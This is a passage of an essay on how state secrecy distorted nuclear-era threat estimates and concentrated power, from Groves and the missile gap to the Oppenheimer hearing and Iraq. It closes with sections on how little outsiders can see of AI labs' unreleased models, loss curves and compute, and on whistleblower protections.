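To judge how soon a rival will have an atomic bomb, a government needs people who know what ore the rival can mine, how long the plants take to build and what spies have reported. Compartmentalisation keeps these people apart, so only a few at the top can combine what they know. An expert who thinks those few are wrong cannot see the evidence behind their estimate. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, General Groves held American atomic intelligence so closely after the war that the Joint Chiefs of Staff formally complained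 that they could not see what he had collected.

Secrecy can also stop people with access to secret information from learning from those without it. Daniel Ellsberg, who had analysed the Vietnam War for the Pentagon and the RAND Corporation, warned Henry Kissinger about this in late 1968, just before Kissinger entered government. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints the passage from Ellsberg's memoir. Ellsberg told Kissinger that he would soon receive perhaps fifteen or twenty clearances higher than top secret. At first Kissinger would feel like a fool for having written about policy without the information these gave him. After about two weeks he would begin to think everyone who lacked it was a fool. He would need two or three years to notice how often the secret reports were wrong. Meanwhile he would find it very hard to learn from outsiders, because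 he would keep asking himself what each would say "if he knew what I know".

This account rests only on Ellsberg's recollection, published more than thirty years later. *Who Will Tell the People?*, The Nation's review of the memoir, cautions that his understanding of his relations with others is open to question. But Ellsberg admitted to the habit himself, which makes the account easier to believe.

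Officials can also release a true but alarming figure and withhold the facts that qualify it. Outsiders cannot check, and they may trust the official more because of the secrecy. The historian Michael Gordin, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, found that Groves's predictions carried more weight with the public than anyone else's because people expected him to have the most secret information.

### The first Soviet bomb

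Groves usually said that the Soviet Union was about twenty years away from building a bomb. He thought it lacked good uranium ore and the industry to process it. Bush, Conant and Szilard believed it could get the ore and build a bomb fairly quickly. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Manhattan Project's secrecy rules stifled these three men in late 1944 and early 1945, while Groves could win arguments by pointing out how little his opponents knew. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute Truman's belief in early 1946 that the American nuclear monopoly would last directly to Groves.

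Bush and Conant advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and senior officials heard the shorter estimates, so "stifled" is a little strong. But secrecy made it hard for anyone to properly compare the evidence for the short and long forecasts. Truman may also have found the prediction of a long monopoly more welcome.

By 1949 Groves had left the army and the officially forecast date for a Soviet bomb had moved much closer. In July the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August. On 3 September an American aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive debris from the explosion. On 20 September CIA analysts issued the same forecast again, apparently because nobody had told them about the debris.

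Compartmentalisation explains that last embarrassment but little of the four-year error. Soviet secrecy damaged the 1949 estimate more than American secrecy did. American agencies had few sources inside the Soviet Union and could not photograph its plants. They did not know that Fuchs had handed over the design, and they based much of their forecast on guesses about uranium supplies.

### Ignorance of the American stockpile

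American planners also lacked basic facts about their own side. In January 1946 the Joint War Plans Committee drew up a plan to attack 17 Soviet cities. It called for 98 atomic bombs and another 98 in reserve, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven.

The 196 figure was a requirement, and planners often ask for more than they expect to get, so the gap does not by itself prove that they misjudged the stock. Better evidence comes from Zaidi and Dafoe, who report that officers drew up war plans in 1945, 1946 and 1947 with little understanding of how many bombs existed or whether aircraft could deliver them. The officers were also unsure how the government would let them use the weapons. None of the bases the bombers were to take off from had storage for atomic bombs or the pits that crews needed to load them.

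In April 1947 the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission reported to Truman on the stockpile. It left the numbers out of the written report and gave them to him aloud.

Secrecy caused almost all of this ignorance, because the government already had the correct number. The ignorance matters for agreements too, because officials who overrate their own arsenal will overrate what they can demand from a rival and see less reason to bargain before the rival catches up.

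### The bomber and missile gaps

In July 1955 the Soviet air force flew its new long-range bomber, the Bison, over a Moscow air show. By the usual account, ten aircraft flew past, circled out of sight and came back with eight more, so that foreign observers counted 28. That same month Eisenhower proposed that the two countries open their skies to each other's reconnaissance aircraft. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who also had a weakness to hide, dismissed the proposal as spying.

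In 1956, American analysts projected that the Soviet Union would have about 800 heavy bombers by 1960, but it ended up with fewer than 200. Air Force officers told a Senate subcommittee that the United States was falling behind, and Congress voted about $900 million more for the Air Force than Eisenhower had asked for.

The U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, crossed the Soviet Union for the first time in July 1956. The first flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bison bombers at any of them. The official estimates of Soviet bomber numbers came down over the next few years.

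After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, Americans began to fear a missile gap. American estimates allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Khrushchev encouraged the fear, once boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. His bluff is close to Fearon's case of a weak state exaggerating its strength, and it worked because nobody outside the Soviet Union could count the missiles.

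The U-2 could not settle the matter because it made only 24 flights over Soviet territory before the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960, and those flights left much of the country unphotographed. Analysts who found no missile bases in the pictures could not rule out bases elsewhere. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite returned film covering more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961, after more satellite pictures, the official estimate was 10 to 25 missile launchers, though the true number ready for use was probably about four.

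Eisenhower had doubted both gaps for years, but he did not publish the photographs. The flights violated Soviet airspace, and the pictures would have shown what the cameras could do. The Soviet government tracked the flights on radar and protested privately, but it did not want to admit publicly that it could not stop them. Both governments therefore had reasons to keep the flights secret, as they had with the Soviet pilots in Korea. Eisenhower's evidence on missiles was also incomplete before the satellite pictures, and publishing it might not have convinced anyone.

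So the public debate continued without the best evidence. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In February 1961 the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, and the White House disowned the remark. The administration did not publicly describe the American lead until October.

These episodes partly support Bohr's view and partly contradict it. Soviet secrecy made very wrong estimates possible, and American secrecy kept voters and most of Congress believing them after President Eisenhower had stopped. But the estimates improved because of two highly secret programmes, the U-2 and Corona. If a rule had required the United States to disclose how it collected intelligence, Eisenhower might have been as badly informed as everyone else.

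### The Team B exercise

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outsiders examine the same classified material as the agency's analysts and write competing estimates. The best-known panel, usually called Team B, assessed Soviet strategic aims. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired it.

Team B accused the CIA of assuming that Soviet leaders shared American ideas about deterrence. It argued that they were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. It projected that the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was closer to half that. The panel also found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one anyway. This reasoning is hard to refute, because any lack of evidence can be explained as good concealment.

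The panel had some reason to be suspicious, since American estimates in the 1960s had repeatedly understated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. But a 1989 CIA review found that the agency's own estimates from 1974 to 1986 had consistently overstated how fast Soviet strategic forces would modernise.

Secrecy played a limited role in Team B's error. The panel's members had the clearances that Ellsberg described, but they still went wrong because of what they assumed about Soviet intentions. Secrecy mattered more afterwards, when it kept the public from examining the panel's argument about submarines. Newspapers reported the panel's conclusions in December 1976, but the government did not release the report until 1992.

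### Mistakes with other causes

People without access to secret information also made large mistakes. In October 1947 about 60 per cent of Americans surveyed thought the Soviet Union was making atomic bombs "in quantity", two years before it tested one. As Zaidi and Dafoe point out, the public was about as wrong as Groves, in the opposite direction. It had done better in September 1945, when about 90 per cent thought that other countries would soon build the bomb. Secrecy is at best a partial explanation for the 1947 error, because the government had little solid information about the Soviet programme that it could have published to correct it.

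Prejudice also contributed to misjudgments. Many American officials and engineers thought Soviet industry was too backward to build a bomb quickly, and they could have believed this even with full access to Soviet documents. British leaders misread Hitler in the 1930s, although his aims had been in print for years. American officials misread Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors partly because they had already decided what it meant.

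All these cases are also famous because somebody got them badly wrong. Nobody has a comparable list of secret estimates that turned out to be right, so the cases cannot show how often secrecy leads to error. The errors also went in both directions. Groves underestimated the Soviet Union, the Air Force overestimated it, and Western governments missed most of the Soviet biological weapons programme for years. Secrecy seems to make errors larger and slower to correct, while fear, budgets and wishful thinking do more to determine whether governments overestimate or underestimate their rivals.

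### What outsiders can know about unreleased AI models

AI companies now hold facts about their technology that governments, including their own, would like to know. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic admits that the world can't see what is going on inside these companies, and proposes to publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

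Until outsiders can buy access to a model and test it themselves, they depend on what its developer chooses to publish. In December 2026 Anthropic published a chart that included three unreleased internal models, dated August, September and November. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

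Outsiders had also greatly overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used to train its models, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each to train. The mistake matters because some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss some highly capable models, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold ten times lower.

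Even this disclosure was selective, because McCandlish said "most" Claude models without naming them. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply on the LessWrong forum page *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the company's largest models could still be above the line.

Estimates of the gap between the United States and China in AI have similar limits. They usually compare closed models, the best of which are American, with models whose weights anyone can download, the best of which are Chinese. Some of these comparisons use a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines each model's results on at least four tests.

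An index like this cannot cover models that outsiders cannot test. If it shows a gap of three months, but an American company has kept a much better model to itself for three months, the real gap could be six months. A Chinese company could be doing the same, which would shrink the gap again. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune their models to do well on particular tests. Some evidence suggests that developers of open models do this more aggressively, which would make the gap larger than it looks. A government that wants to justify racing can choose whichever of these corrections supports its case.

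### OpenAI and Anthropic publish their training data

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published by OpenAI on 22 November 2026, gave the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, released in 2022. Pretraining loss is one of the numbers that AI companies guard most closely. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that publishing it would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but thought shared safety standards were urgent enough to justify it. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka welcomed the post as rare transparency from a closed lab.

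Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text one token at a time. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a loss of 0.90 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41 per cent, and a loss of 0.70 means about 50 per cent.

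The data showed a change that outsiders could not have measured. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

The curve is open to some doubt. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, so others cannot repeat the test. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz reports Ord's suspicion in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) and thinks such an artefact is unlikely but possible.

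Pachocki also proposed common limits, based on loss and other measures, that companies would not cross until they could monitor their models better. He expects new abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be, so a rival who knew a model's exact loss would still have to guess what the model could do.

Comparing companies is harder still. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens has a loss per token of 0.90, while one that divides it into 130 has a loss per token of 0.69 and appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Companies can correct for this only if they disclose how they measured the loss.

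Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It published its own curve, going back to the first Claude model, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that loss misses what models learn during reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward them for solving problems and behaving well. The main evidence comes from OpenAI's models. The scores below are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index, as Faisal reports them.

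| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different abilities. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan concluded that loss indicates the least a model can probably do, but not the most. A limit on loss could also push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that companies could use a pause at the limit to find better ways of training.

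Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tries to measure how much of models' progress does not show up in their loss. Among open models that reason step by step, capability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as capability at the open-model frontier, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same holds for closed models, which is uncertain, a government that tracked only loss would miss about half of its rival's progress.

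The two companies' disclosures are still useful, because each curve shows whether that company is speeding up. But a government cannot use them to rank the companies, and it has to rely on each company's own measurements.

Letting independent evaluators inside a company solves part of this problem. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so readers at least know something is missing. The evaluators also found that much of the redacted evidence had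 several plausible interpretations. They and Anthropic's researchers, who could see all of it, remained quite uncertain what it meant.

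## Who gains power at home when secrecy grows

Secrecy rules affect which officials help make policy and what those officials know. Whoever controls clearances can leave opponents out of a discussion, or have them removed by suggesting that they are careless or disloyal. Officials with access can also appeal to facts that their opponents are not allowed to see. Leslie Groves did all of this as head of the Manhattan Project.

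### Groves's growing authority

Groves was an army engineer whose first task on the project was to build the plants that would make atomic fuel. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how he then took charge of scientific research, weapon design, security and intelligence. By 1945 he was helping plan the bombing of Japan and shape foreign policy. His biographer, Robert Norris, called compartmentalisation the "secret of Groves's power". People who knew only their own part of the project depended on Groves for the rest, and he often acted before even his allies could object.

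Groves's forecast of a twenty-year monopoly shows how this worked. The United States and Britain had been secretly buying up uranium through an agency called the Combined Development Trust. In December 1945 Groves claimed that it controlled 97 per cent of the world's uranium output and 65 per cent of its thorium. This gave him some grounds for his forecast, but he kept the evidence to himself because he treated the buying as a state secret. His critics therefore could not point out that a share of current output was weak evidence of how much ore a large country might find on its own territory.

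Groves also tried to choose who gave advice. When the State Department sought consultants on international control in early 1946, he recommended his own technical advisers and almost prevented Lilienthal's group from forming. Had he succeeded, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report might have come from people who owed their access to him. At various times he portrayed Bohr, Szilard, Oppenheimer and Lilienthal as careless with secrets or worse, although in 1944 he had agreed with Bush that Bohr was unlikely to be indiscreet.

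### The spy scare of February 1946

After the war, Congress had to decide who would run the American atomic programme. The May–Johnson bill, which Truman endorsed in October 1945, would have given sweeping powers to a commission strongly influenced by the armed forces. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Groves, Bush and Conant testified for it, and Oppenheimer accepted it with some misgivings. Many scientists at the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories objected, support declined, and Truman withdrew his backing. On 20 December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for civilian control. Groves complained that it had weak security provisions, gave the military too small a role and put the bombs under civilian control.

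On 3 February 1946, during hearings on McMahon's bill, the broadcaster Drew Pearson reported that the Soviet Union had a spy ring in Canada. The Canadian government had known about the spies since the previous September, when Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk, left the Soviet embassy in Ottawa with a bundle of documents. The government announced arrests on 15 February.

Somebody leaked a five-month-old secret at a convenient moment for opponents of the bill. Zaidi and Dafoe think Groves may have been the confidential source behind the sensational news reports, but historians also suspect the Justice Department or the FBI, perhaps its director, J. Edgar Hoover. The timing is only weak evidence of who leaked the secret, because it shows only who stood to gain.

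Army officers used the news. On 18 February the Pittsburgh Press, in a story reproduced on the forum page *Canada espionage case (2-15-46)*, reported that they were concerned about "multiple leaks" and complained that the law did too little to protect atomic information. In March Groves released details about Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the Canadian project and spied for the Soviet Union. According to a newspaper report of 21 March in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, Groves turned down May's request for another visit in spring 1945 because he worried that May was learning more than his own work required. The story made compartmentalisation look wise, although May had already visited three times.

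Public and official support for both civilian and international control dropped sharply, and support for the May–Johnson bill rose. The scientists who had campaigned for international control were unprepared. Some backed away from it after hearing rumours that the House Un-American Activities Committee would investigate staff at Oak Ridge.

Even so, the May–Johnson bill did not recover. The Senate approved McMahon's bill on 1 June, and civilians took over the programme and the bombs. But Congress had made the bill much stricter. McMahon's "Dissemination of Information" section became "Control of Information", the armed forces got a liaison committee, and people who passed on secrets to harm the United States could face the death penalty. Groves got much of the secrecy he wanted, although he lost the fight over who would run the programme.

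Groves himself later played down the importance of the spying in Canada. The damage was worse than the public knew, because nobody had yet found Klaus Fuchs. Tighter rules on who could receive information would not have stopped Fuchs, who had been entitled to receive it. People were right that Soviet espionage was serious, but the scare strengthened a system that had already failed to stop Fuchs, the worst case.

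### The secret debate over the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 led some American advisers to call for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. The Super would use an ordinary atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to start a fusion reaction in deuterium, and adding more deuterium would make the explosion larger. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) calls the debate that followed "fierce but largely secret" and names about 25 scientists who took part.

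The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers what to do about the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October. It thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, with an explosive effect some hundreds of times that of existing bombs. None of the eight members present endorsed a high-priority programme. The same report recommended looking for ways to make more fissile material and developing atomic weapons for the battlefield, so the members were not opposed to nuclear weapons as such.

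Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to give up the Super unconditionally. They argued that it might become "a weapon of genocide", and that if the Soviet Union built and used one, the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because nobody could be sure the weapon worked without testing it, and other countries would probably detect a test.

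All eight also asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement. They suggested telling people how destructive the weapon would be, that it would use deuterium and that it had no known peaceful purpose. The government could keep secret how to start the reaction and the design's probable need for tritium, a scarcer form of hydrogen. This would have allowed a public debate about building the bomb without revealing how to make it.

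Truman insisted on keeping even the existence of the H-bomb debate secret. Wellerstein (2021) explains in *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* that the public knew nothing of it until a leak that November. Senator Edwin Johnson, co-sponsor of the May–Johnson bill, described the project on television while arguing for tighter secrecy.

Two of the five atomic energy commissioners favoured an all-out effort, two opposed it and one was "astraddle", according to Time's *The H-Bomb Delay*. Truman referred the matter to the commission's chairman, Lilienthal; Acheson, now secretary of state; and the defence secretary, Louis Johnson. They met on 31 January 1950, a few days after Fuchs confessed, and discussed whether his information had given the Soviet Union a head start. Acheson and Johnson voted to go ahead and Lilienthal voted against. Truman announced the decision that afternoon.

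Some participants in the debate knew very little. George Kennan, who headed the State Department's policy planning staff, was Acheson's senior adviser on the subject. McGeorge Bundy recounted in The New York Review of Books that Kennan never knew how many atomic bombs the country had, or how powerful they were compared with the Hiroshima bomb or a future hydrogen bomb. Without those facts, Kennan could not judge the committee's claim that existing bombs were enough. Secrecy was part of the reason he lacked them, but he also never asked. Bundy found that the participants, including those who lost the debate, accepted Truman's rule in principle.

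An open debate might well have ended the same way. The Soviet test had frightened many Americans, and McMahon, the champion of civilian control, lobbied hard for the hydrogen bomb. But the offer Fermi and Rabi proposed would have had a better chance of being considered. As it was, nobody outside a small circle could support or criticise it before Truman decided.

### Oppenheimer's call for candour

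In 1952 the State Department appointed a panel of consultants on disarmament, again chaired by Oppenheimer. According to a department record from that September (Truman Library, 1952), the members wondered whether to write a report at all, because they feared that journalists such as the Alsop brothers would keep prying until it leaked. They finished one in January 1953, and it urged the government to be more candid with the public about the arms race.

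In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, published that July, Oppenheimer (1953) argued that the government should release rough numbers of American weapons, their probable effects, the changes likely over the next few years and its general estimate of Soviet strength. He thought the Soviet government could already work out the American figures from published material, so secrecy mostly affected Americans, who would not venture an opinion if they believed somebody else knew the truth. "Today public opinion cannot exist in this field," he wrote.

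Some officials feared that frank information would cause despair or a demand for preventive war, and he replied that ignorance was more dangerous. Others feared that it would help the enemy, but he thought peace was safer if Moscow understood American strength. His second reply is close to the argument that hidden strength leads rivals to miscalculate.

Secrecy also misled people who had once been insiders. A former president who had received briefings on the Soviet programme had publicly doubted that the evidence was sound. Groves, the officer who had run the Manhattan Project, then said much the same. Oppenheimer, without naming Groves, explained that the officer was wrong because he no longer had access to the evidence. Groves had once dismissed his own critics on the same grounds.

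Oppenheimer faced this problem himself. He told readers that the Soviet Union was about four years behind in atomic weapons but admitted that he could not show them the evidence. They had to trust him because of his clearance, which he was about to lose.

### The hearing of 1954

In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide who had pressed for the hydrogen bomb, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to block Oppenheimer's access to secrets while they investigated the charge. A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954.

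Some of the questions concerned his advice on the Super. In an exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, the commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, read out a line from the majority's 1949 statement: "We believe a super bomb should never be produced." Oppenheimer had testified that his opposition was neither unqualified nor permanent, but he now had to concede that the statement opposed the whole programme. Robb could use classified files to prepare such questions. Oppenheimer's lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when secret matters came up.

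Groves, who had insisted on clearing Oppenheimer in 1943, testified that he would not clear him under the law as he now read it. The board voted two to one against restoring the clearance, and the commission upheld that decision four to one.

The case against Oppenheimer had some substance, because he had many Communist friends before the war and had lied to security officers in 1943. The commission's majority said it was judging his character and associations, not his opinions on the hydrogen bomb. But the government had known the main facts for years and kept using his advice. Galison and Bernstein write that his opposition to the weapon later hurt him. In 2022 the US energy secretary annulled the decision, calling the process flawed.

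Whatever the commissioners' motives, the hearing gave other advisers a reason to be careful. The government had asked Oppenheimer for a confidential opinion in 1949, and five years later its lawyer used that opinion against him. An adviser who loses his clearance also loses access to the classified information he would need to show that a policy is mistaken.

### Secrecy as a form of regulation

In 1997 a commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan gave Congress a general account of how secrecy works inside a government. Moynihan's *Chairman's Foreword* describes secrecy as a kind of regulation. The government publishes ordinary regulations because they tell citizens how they must behave. Secrecy rules determine what citizens may know, but citizens cannot see what the rules cover, so they cannot challenge them as they might challenge a tax or a safety standard.

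Moynihan compares government offices to traders in a market that works badly. An office gives up a secret only in exchange for another secret or some other advantage, such as a seat at a meeting. Officials who need information may not know it exists, and so cannot ask for it.

The main example is VENONA, an army project that decoded Soviet messages about spying in the United States. From 1948 the FBI received the results and kept most of them in Hoover's vault. The army and the FBI did not tell the CIA until 1952, apparently because they thought Communists had infiltrated its wartime predecessor. There is no definitive evidence that anyone told Truman, who kept dismissing accusations that the decoded messages supported. The Soviet Union learned of the project in 1948 from an American cipher clerk, and later from the British spy Kim Philby.

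Hoover passed on other information, but in a form that damaged his case. In May 1946 he sent one of Truman's friends a list of people in an alleged Soviet spy ring in Washington. It included Alger Hiss, whom VENONA later appeared to implicate, but Acheson was at the top. Acheson had just overseen the American plan for international control, and anyone who knew him would have found it hard to take the list seriously. Truman needed the decoded messages to tell which accusations were sound.

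Moynihan's commission also found that officials routinely leaked classified material to win policy disputes. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* warns that this gives "a huge advantage to the least scrupulous players". An official who obeys the rules cannot answer a selective leak, because the answer is classified too. The leaks about Canada in 1946 fit this pattern.

About two million officials and a million people in industry could classify information, and in 1995 they marked nearly 400,000 items Top Secret. That figure somewhat overstates the number of secrets, since about 374,000 of the markings were "derivative", meaning that they relied on earlier classification decisions. The commission proposed a law that would have required officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure before classifying anything. The law would also have ended most secrecy after ten years unless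 an agency justified an extension, and it included a provision that nothing in it authorised withholding information from Congress.

### Threat inflation

Control of secrets can also help a government persuade the public that a danger is larger or more certain than the evidence supports. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Chaim Kaufmann, 2004) examines how the Bush administration did this before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

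Kaufmann proposes several signs that officials are inflating a threat rather than being cautious about a rival. They may make claims that no disinterested expert would find plausible, or assume the worst case on a series of unrelated questions. They may accept alarming intelligence on weaker evidence than they demand for reassuring intelligence. They may also argue in a circle, as when the administration used Saddam Hussein's hostility as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his hostility.

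Shortly before Congress voted on war with Iraq in October 2002, the Bush administration released part of an intelligence estimate on the country's weapons. It kept forty caveats and dissents secret until July 2003. In one of them, the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were not meant for a nuclear programme. The administration also did not disclose a captured al-Qaeda planner's statement that the group's leaders had considered working with Saddam Hussein and rejected the idea.

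Publishing only some documents can badly mislead readers even if every published document is genuine. Suppose a government has ten independent analyses of whether a rival has a weapon, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right. Four conclude that the rival has it and six that it does not. A reader who initially puts the chance of a weapon at 50 per cent should lower it to about 31 per cent after reading all ten. If the same reader sees only the four positive analyses and takes them for the whole file, the estimate will rise to about 84 per cent. A more suspicious reader would discount the four but would not know by how much.

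Kaufmann thinks control over intelligence was probably necessary for the war. He also gives weight to the president's authority in foreign policy, the weakness of the press and the opposition, the shock of the September 2001 attacks, and the way officials changed the question about Iraq. Until 2002 most experts had asked whether the United States could contain Iraq within its region, and they thought it could. The administration asked instead whether Saddam might attack Americans at home.

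Critics doubt that secrecy and presidential power explain so much. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) finds the explanation in a political culture where opposing military action looks unpatriotic, rather than in executive power or public fear. An essay on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that officials cannot create support for a war from nothing, because their claims must fit what the public already believes about threats and force. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* blames interest groups that profit from expensive foreign policies, whose costs are spread too thinly for anyone to organise against them.

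Kaufmann's own evidence partly supports the critics. He says the information needed to refute nearly all the administration's claims was available before the war, both inside and outside the government. If so, publishing the forty dissents might not have changed the vote. But it would have given doubtful members of Congress something official to cite, which matters when an opponent can say that critics have not seen the intelligence.

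### Do outsiders favour cooperation more?

Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that secrecy hinders cooperation partly because people outside the secret often favour cooperation more than those inside it. The polls of 1945 only partly support this. In September about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb with other countries, while Stimson, who had full access to it, was urging Truman to approach Moscow. In October only 17 per cent favoured international control through the UN Security Council, but 67 per cent wanted the leading powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war.

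These answers contradict each other less than they seem to. A promise not to use the bomb would have let the United States keep its bombs and its secrets, while international control would have required it to give up both. Many Americans wanted the benefits of an agreement without the sacrifices. In a 1947 poll, a majority thought atomic bombs made war less likely, but a majority was also willing to start an atomic war.

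Public opinion sometimes pushed officials towards restraint. Domestic pressure led Truman to commit to international control in late 1945, before his secretary of state had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. The public's dislike of preventive war also discouraged officials from exploring an "atomic league" of friendly states that might have had to fight such a war.

In other cases, secrecy helped conciliatory leaders. Nixon's opening to China and the Oslo talks both began in private because hostile publics might have stopped them. Stimson's proposal of September 1945 did not stay private. When the cabinet discussed it on 21 September, some of those present wrongly thought he wanted to give the Soviet Union the bomb. The next day, newspapers reported that Henry Wallace, who supported Stimson, had proposed handing over the secret of the bomb, which most Americans opposed.

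People with clearances disagreed among themselves at least as much as they disagreed with the public. Groves and Oppenheimer both had wide access, as did supporters and opponents of the hydrogen bomb. Access to secrets does not seem to have made people hawkish. Secrecy mattered more because it let one group of insiders exclude another and kept the excluded group from appealing to the public with evidence.

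Polls on AI leave a similar gap. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including majorities in both parties, while 8 per cent thought development was too slow. This suggests public support for restraint, but it does not show how many Americans would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres in exchange for a slowdown in both countries.

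### The politics of the AI race

Companies and officials have used the idea of a race with China to argue for policies at home. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI companies from regulation by US states and to preserve their freedom to train models on copyrighted material. It argued that state regulation and limits on training data would help China. Both policies would also have benefited OpenAI, though that does not make the argument wrong.

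Governments were also changing their emphasis. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the US government turned its safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both continued to test models for dangerous abilities, so the new names are better evidence of how officials wanted the work to be seen than of what the staff did.

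The argument that the country must win a technology race does not always persuade legislators. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, although the moratorium's supporters had warned that differing state rules would hold the country back against China.

*The Manhattan Trap*, a 2025 study that treats the race for superintelligence as an assurance game, counts damage to liberal democracy among the race's three main dangers. A government that believed the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the others would have reason to concentrate the work in a secret project. Courts, legislators and voters could then find it very hard to restrain the few people who controlled that project. This is a forecast, but Groves's career gives it some support.

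The interests of AI companies and security agencies already overlap. When American agencies accused Chinese companies in September 2026 of copying American models, much of the evidence would have been in company logs and classified files. The accusation may well be correct, but outsiders who want to argue that the threat justifies less than those warning of it claim have to do so without seeing most of that evidence, much as critics of Groves did.

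Employees are one of the few sources of independent information. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff could lose their shares in the company under their exit agreements if they criticised it. OpenAI dropped those terms after journalists exposed them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, barred developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also required large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

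The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer in another role who notices a problem may have to rely on ordinary employment law. It also applies only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that Anthropic considers too high. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill that proposed broader protection, including for contractors.

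The California law also protects reports to managers, federal authorities and the state's attorney general, but it gives no similar protection to employees who go to a journalist. If a government classified part of a company's work, even the permitted channels would be harder to use, because an employee would first have to find an official cleared to hear the report.

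## Whether scientists can build trust that governments lack

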